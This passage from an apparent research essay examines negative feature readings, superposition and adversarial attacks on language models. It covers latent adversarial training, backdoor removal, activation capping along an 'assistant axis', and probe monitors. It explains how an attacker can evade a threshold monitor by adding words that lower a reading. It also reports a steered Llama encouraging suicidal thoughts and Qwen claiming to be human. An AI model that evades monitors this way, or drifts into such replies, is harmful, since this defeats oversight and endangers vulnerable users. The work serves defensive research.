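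More recent steering experiments on language models don't show a retreat to a constant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates a chat model's default assistant character from other characters it can play. They computed it by subtracting the average activation over many roles from the average for the default assistant. When steered far away from the assistant, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B wrote mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen 3 32B often claimed to be human, with a birthplace and years of work experience.

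These responses don't look arbitrary, because roles such as ghosts, hermits and bards lie at that end of the direction. Steering models without chat training towards the assistant end also made them mention spiritual or religious purposes less often. So the opposite end seems to represent characters that the models learnt from their original training text.

### A trained response in the wrong context

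A network may store two features along one direction, as h = x₁ − x₂, so that a negative h normally represents x₂. The network has then learnt how to respond to a negative h, but only on text that contains x₂. If x₁ is chess and x₂ is tax law, a strange prompt about neither might push h to −8, and the model might start writing about tax.

Training the same model several times could distinguish this case from one where training left the response undetermined. An undetermined response could differ between runs that fit the data equally well, and it needn't resemble anything the model does on ordinary text. If the response is one the model learned for tax law, the strange prompt should raise the probability of the same words as real text about tax does.

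The two 2025 papers that link adversarial inputs to superposition support the second account, though not in language models. Stevinson and colleagues gave their small classifiers a task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the class with the largest total is correct. They could therefore check that an attack changed the prediction without changing the right answer. In the linear version, the most efficient attack from class j to class k changes input i in proportion to

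vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the direction that represents input i, and vⱼ and vₖ are the directions of the two classes. The table applies this to an attack from class 1 to class 2 in a made-up network with four classes in two dimensions.

| Class | Direction | Change to the class's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Half of the attack goes into classes 3 and 4, which are neither the true class nor the target. Raising class 3 works because it lowers the reading for class 1.

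When Stevinson and colleagues gave a network as many dimensions as classes, it represented the classes along perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They also forced just one class to be perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

Attacks can also carry over between networks trained separately on seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged their features differently and only 18% of attacks carried over. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly the same and 94% of attacks carried over. If language models behave similarly, a prompt that exploits the negative side of a feature in one model might work in another trained on similar text.

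Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made the features sparser to increase superposition, the networks became more vulnerable to changes with a tenth of the average input norm. Training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced the number of features they represented per dimension.

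However, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, and Gorton and Lewis do not establish why. One possible reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't combine many small overlaps. If so, a feature's negative side could be harder to exploit when it clearly belongs to one other feature than when it overlaps slightly with many.

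Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used SAE reconstruction error as a proxy. The error was lower for robust versions of the classifier, which they interpret as less superposition. It might also be lower because robust classifiers discard fine detail, leaving less to reconstruct. An attack that took many small steps raised the average number of active latents at the last stage from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. A large increase there is therefore not a general sign of an attack.

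### From images to tokens

These results show that overlap between features can make a network vulnerable, but not that an attacker can exploit this with token sequences. An attacker who can only change whole tokens can't produce some combinations of features, but can rewrite the entire prompt and so make much larger changes.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each input number was a list of zeros with a single 1, which is a standard way to represent a token. Although the network's features were perpendicular, attacks that replaced the zeros with small values still succeeded, so a network can be vulnerable without superposition. But the altered lists don't represent any number. The network was right on every valid input, so an attacker limited to valid numbers, as a prompt writer is limited to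 tokens, would have found no errors.

In their image experiments, attacks on the classifier with the added narrow layer shifted the original classifier's scores in similar ways but didn't make it misclassify the images. They caution that constrained attacks, including prompts that get language models to break their rules, may not be able to activate the right combinations of features.

Interference can probably push readings down in language models too, but the success rates from these experiments may not carry over. A direct test would be to add up the interference on prompts found by a token search.

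### Training against altered activations

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for activations that its training text doesn't produce. Let f(x) be the activations at some layer and g the rest of the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that first searches for a change δ, of length at most ε, that makes g(f(x) + δ) give a harmful answer. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a harmless answer despite δ. Training repeats both steps many times, usually with changes at several layers.

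The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the score on the MMLU exam. The adversarial version was also trained against changes to the token embeddings, so the improvement doesn't come only from the deeper layers.

| Version | Model's reply begins with a harmful opening | GCG prompts | GCG with many harmful examples | Exam score |
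|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| Trained to refuse, with adversarial training | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

The adversarial version took 9 times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, a method that trains on prompts found by GCG took about 6,600 times as much.

If text can make a feature negative, this kind of training has a clear advantage, because it can correct the model's response before anyone finds that text. The closest evidence comes from backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. Like text that makes a one-sided feature negative, a trigger almost never appears in ordinary text. Sheshadri and colleagues found that latent adversarial training made it much easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger.

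However, they had a rough description of the behaviour they wanted to remove. There may be no such description for a feature whose negative side nobody has explored. Without one, the inner search can only push the model away from good answers, not towards a particular bad one. In their experiments with harmful requests, this untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

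A training recipe in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) limits each change δ to a length below 6. Even if the whole change went into one feature at one token, it could not lower a reading of 0 past −6. If text can lower the reading to −20, training with this limit may not cover that case, although changes at several layers can add up. The inner search may also never test the direction −u, because it selects for the most harmful change.

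A more targeted method would change one feature at a time. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes one such method, which removes features linked to refusal during training. Training the negative side would require reversing the feature instead of removing it.

If no text makes the feature negative, correcting the response protects only against people who can alter activations. They are a real threat to models with public weights. For other models, the effort is mostly wasted, and the training can take a lot of computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an eight-step inner search takes about two-thirds of the computation. Running the search on a copy of the model without the least important quarter of its MLP neurons, and training only a small added module,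 cut the total computation by about 30% on average but made the model somewhat less robust. The training may also use up some of the model's capacity, as Llama 3's lower exam score suggests.

Training on both continuous changes and real text attacks reduces the risk of wasted effort. *MixAT* (2025) combines the two and reports better robustness than earlier methods that used only one. The text attacks focus training on activations that prompts can produce, while the continuous changes cover some that a text search would miss. Robustness to text and robustness to steering still need separate tests, since Mishra and colleagues found that a model can have one without the other.

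### What a very low reading means for a monitor

Like the network, a monitor for a one-sided feature has no strongly negative readings in its training data. Suppose a probe for chess gives log-odds of 2r − 8, where r is the reading, and was fitted to readings between 0 and 8. At a reading of 0, its estimated probability of chess is about 0.03%. At −10, the estimate is below one in a trillion. The probe's confidence grows as the reading falls further below the training range, although nobody has checked what such readings mean.

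A very low reading could come from an opposite concept, an unrelated feature, many small overlaps, or an activation of unusual length. It is better to treat such a reading as a sign of unfamiliar input than as strong evidence that chess is absent.

One can design a model to be cautious in such cases. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 if it was right, −4 if it was wrong, and 0 for not answering. With ten classes, a blind guess gets −3.5 on average. As the inputs became less familiar, the predicted rewards for guessing moved towards this average, and the classifiers declined to answer more often. A linear probe has no built-in option to decline, but adding a second, lower threshold can give it one.

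A two-sided threshold is most useful when low readings are linked to unwanted behaviour. It is a weak defence against someone trying to evade the monitor. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm above 5, and a harmful request has a reading of 8. An attacker can avoid the alarm by adding words that lower the reading to 1. A second threshold at −5 would catch the attacker only if the added words pushed the reading below −5.

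The second threshold also causes false alarms. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks, and 20 of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless requests fall below the threshold. This would produce about 1,020 alarms, of which only 2% are real. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second check that takes little compute, but not if it blocks the request.

The monitor should also check every token. He et al. prove that correcting activations only at the last token generally can't stop an attack on earlier tokens, because attention carries the altered content forward. A negative reading in the middle of a prompt could likewise affect the answer even if the last token's reading is normal.

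### Keeping a reading above a floor

On some directions, such as the assistant direction that Lu and colleagues studied, only the low side needs watching. They ranked characters along the main axis of variation between roles, which is close to the assistant direction. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end, so nearly every other character lies on the same side of it.

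Ordinary conversation can push readings to that side. Lu and colleagues had language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. Readings stayed near the assistant's usual range when the topic was coding or writing, but fell much further in conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reading, so a single message can change the reading a lot.

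Harmful answers were moderately more likely when the reading was low. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play various roles and then asked it harmful questions. The correlation between the first reading and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The distance along the direction therefore doesn't show which character the model has adopted.

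To keep the model near its usual range, they replaced each activation h at certain layers with

h − v · min(h · v − κ, 0),

where v is the assistant direction, taken here to have length one, and κ is a floor. With a floor of 5, a reading of 9 stays at 9 and a reading of 3 rises to 5. If one measures the reading r from the floor, the edit simply replaces r with ReLU(r). It therefore settles by hand what training left open, since later layers can no longer receive a negative value.

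In Qwen and Llama, the edit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used role-play to get around the models' rules. Scores on four tests of general ability didn't fall. The 60% figure may be slightly optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on the same kinds of tests. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 responses, which they say is about the average for the default assistant. The edit must therefore have changed many ordinary activations as well as unusual ones, and it is encouraging that this did so little damage.

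For a feature that is almost never negative, one could set the floor just below its lowest reading in a large corpus. The edit would then change nothing on that corpus, and it would never act if no text could produce a lower reading. Unlike adversarial training, the edit doesn't alter the weights. Lu and colleagues had to apply it at several neighbouring layers to get a useful effect, so a floor at a single layer may not be enough.

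The main risk is that the negative side holds a rare but legitimate feature. If a network stores two features as h = x₁ − x₂, a floor at zero removes x₂. The loss would not show up in a corpus too small to contain x₂, and tests of general ability might miss it too.
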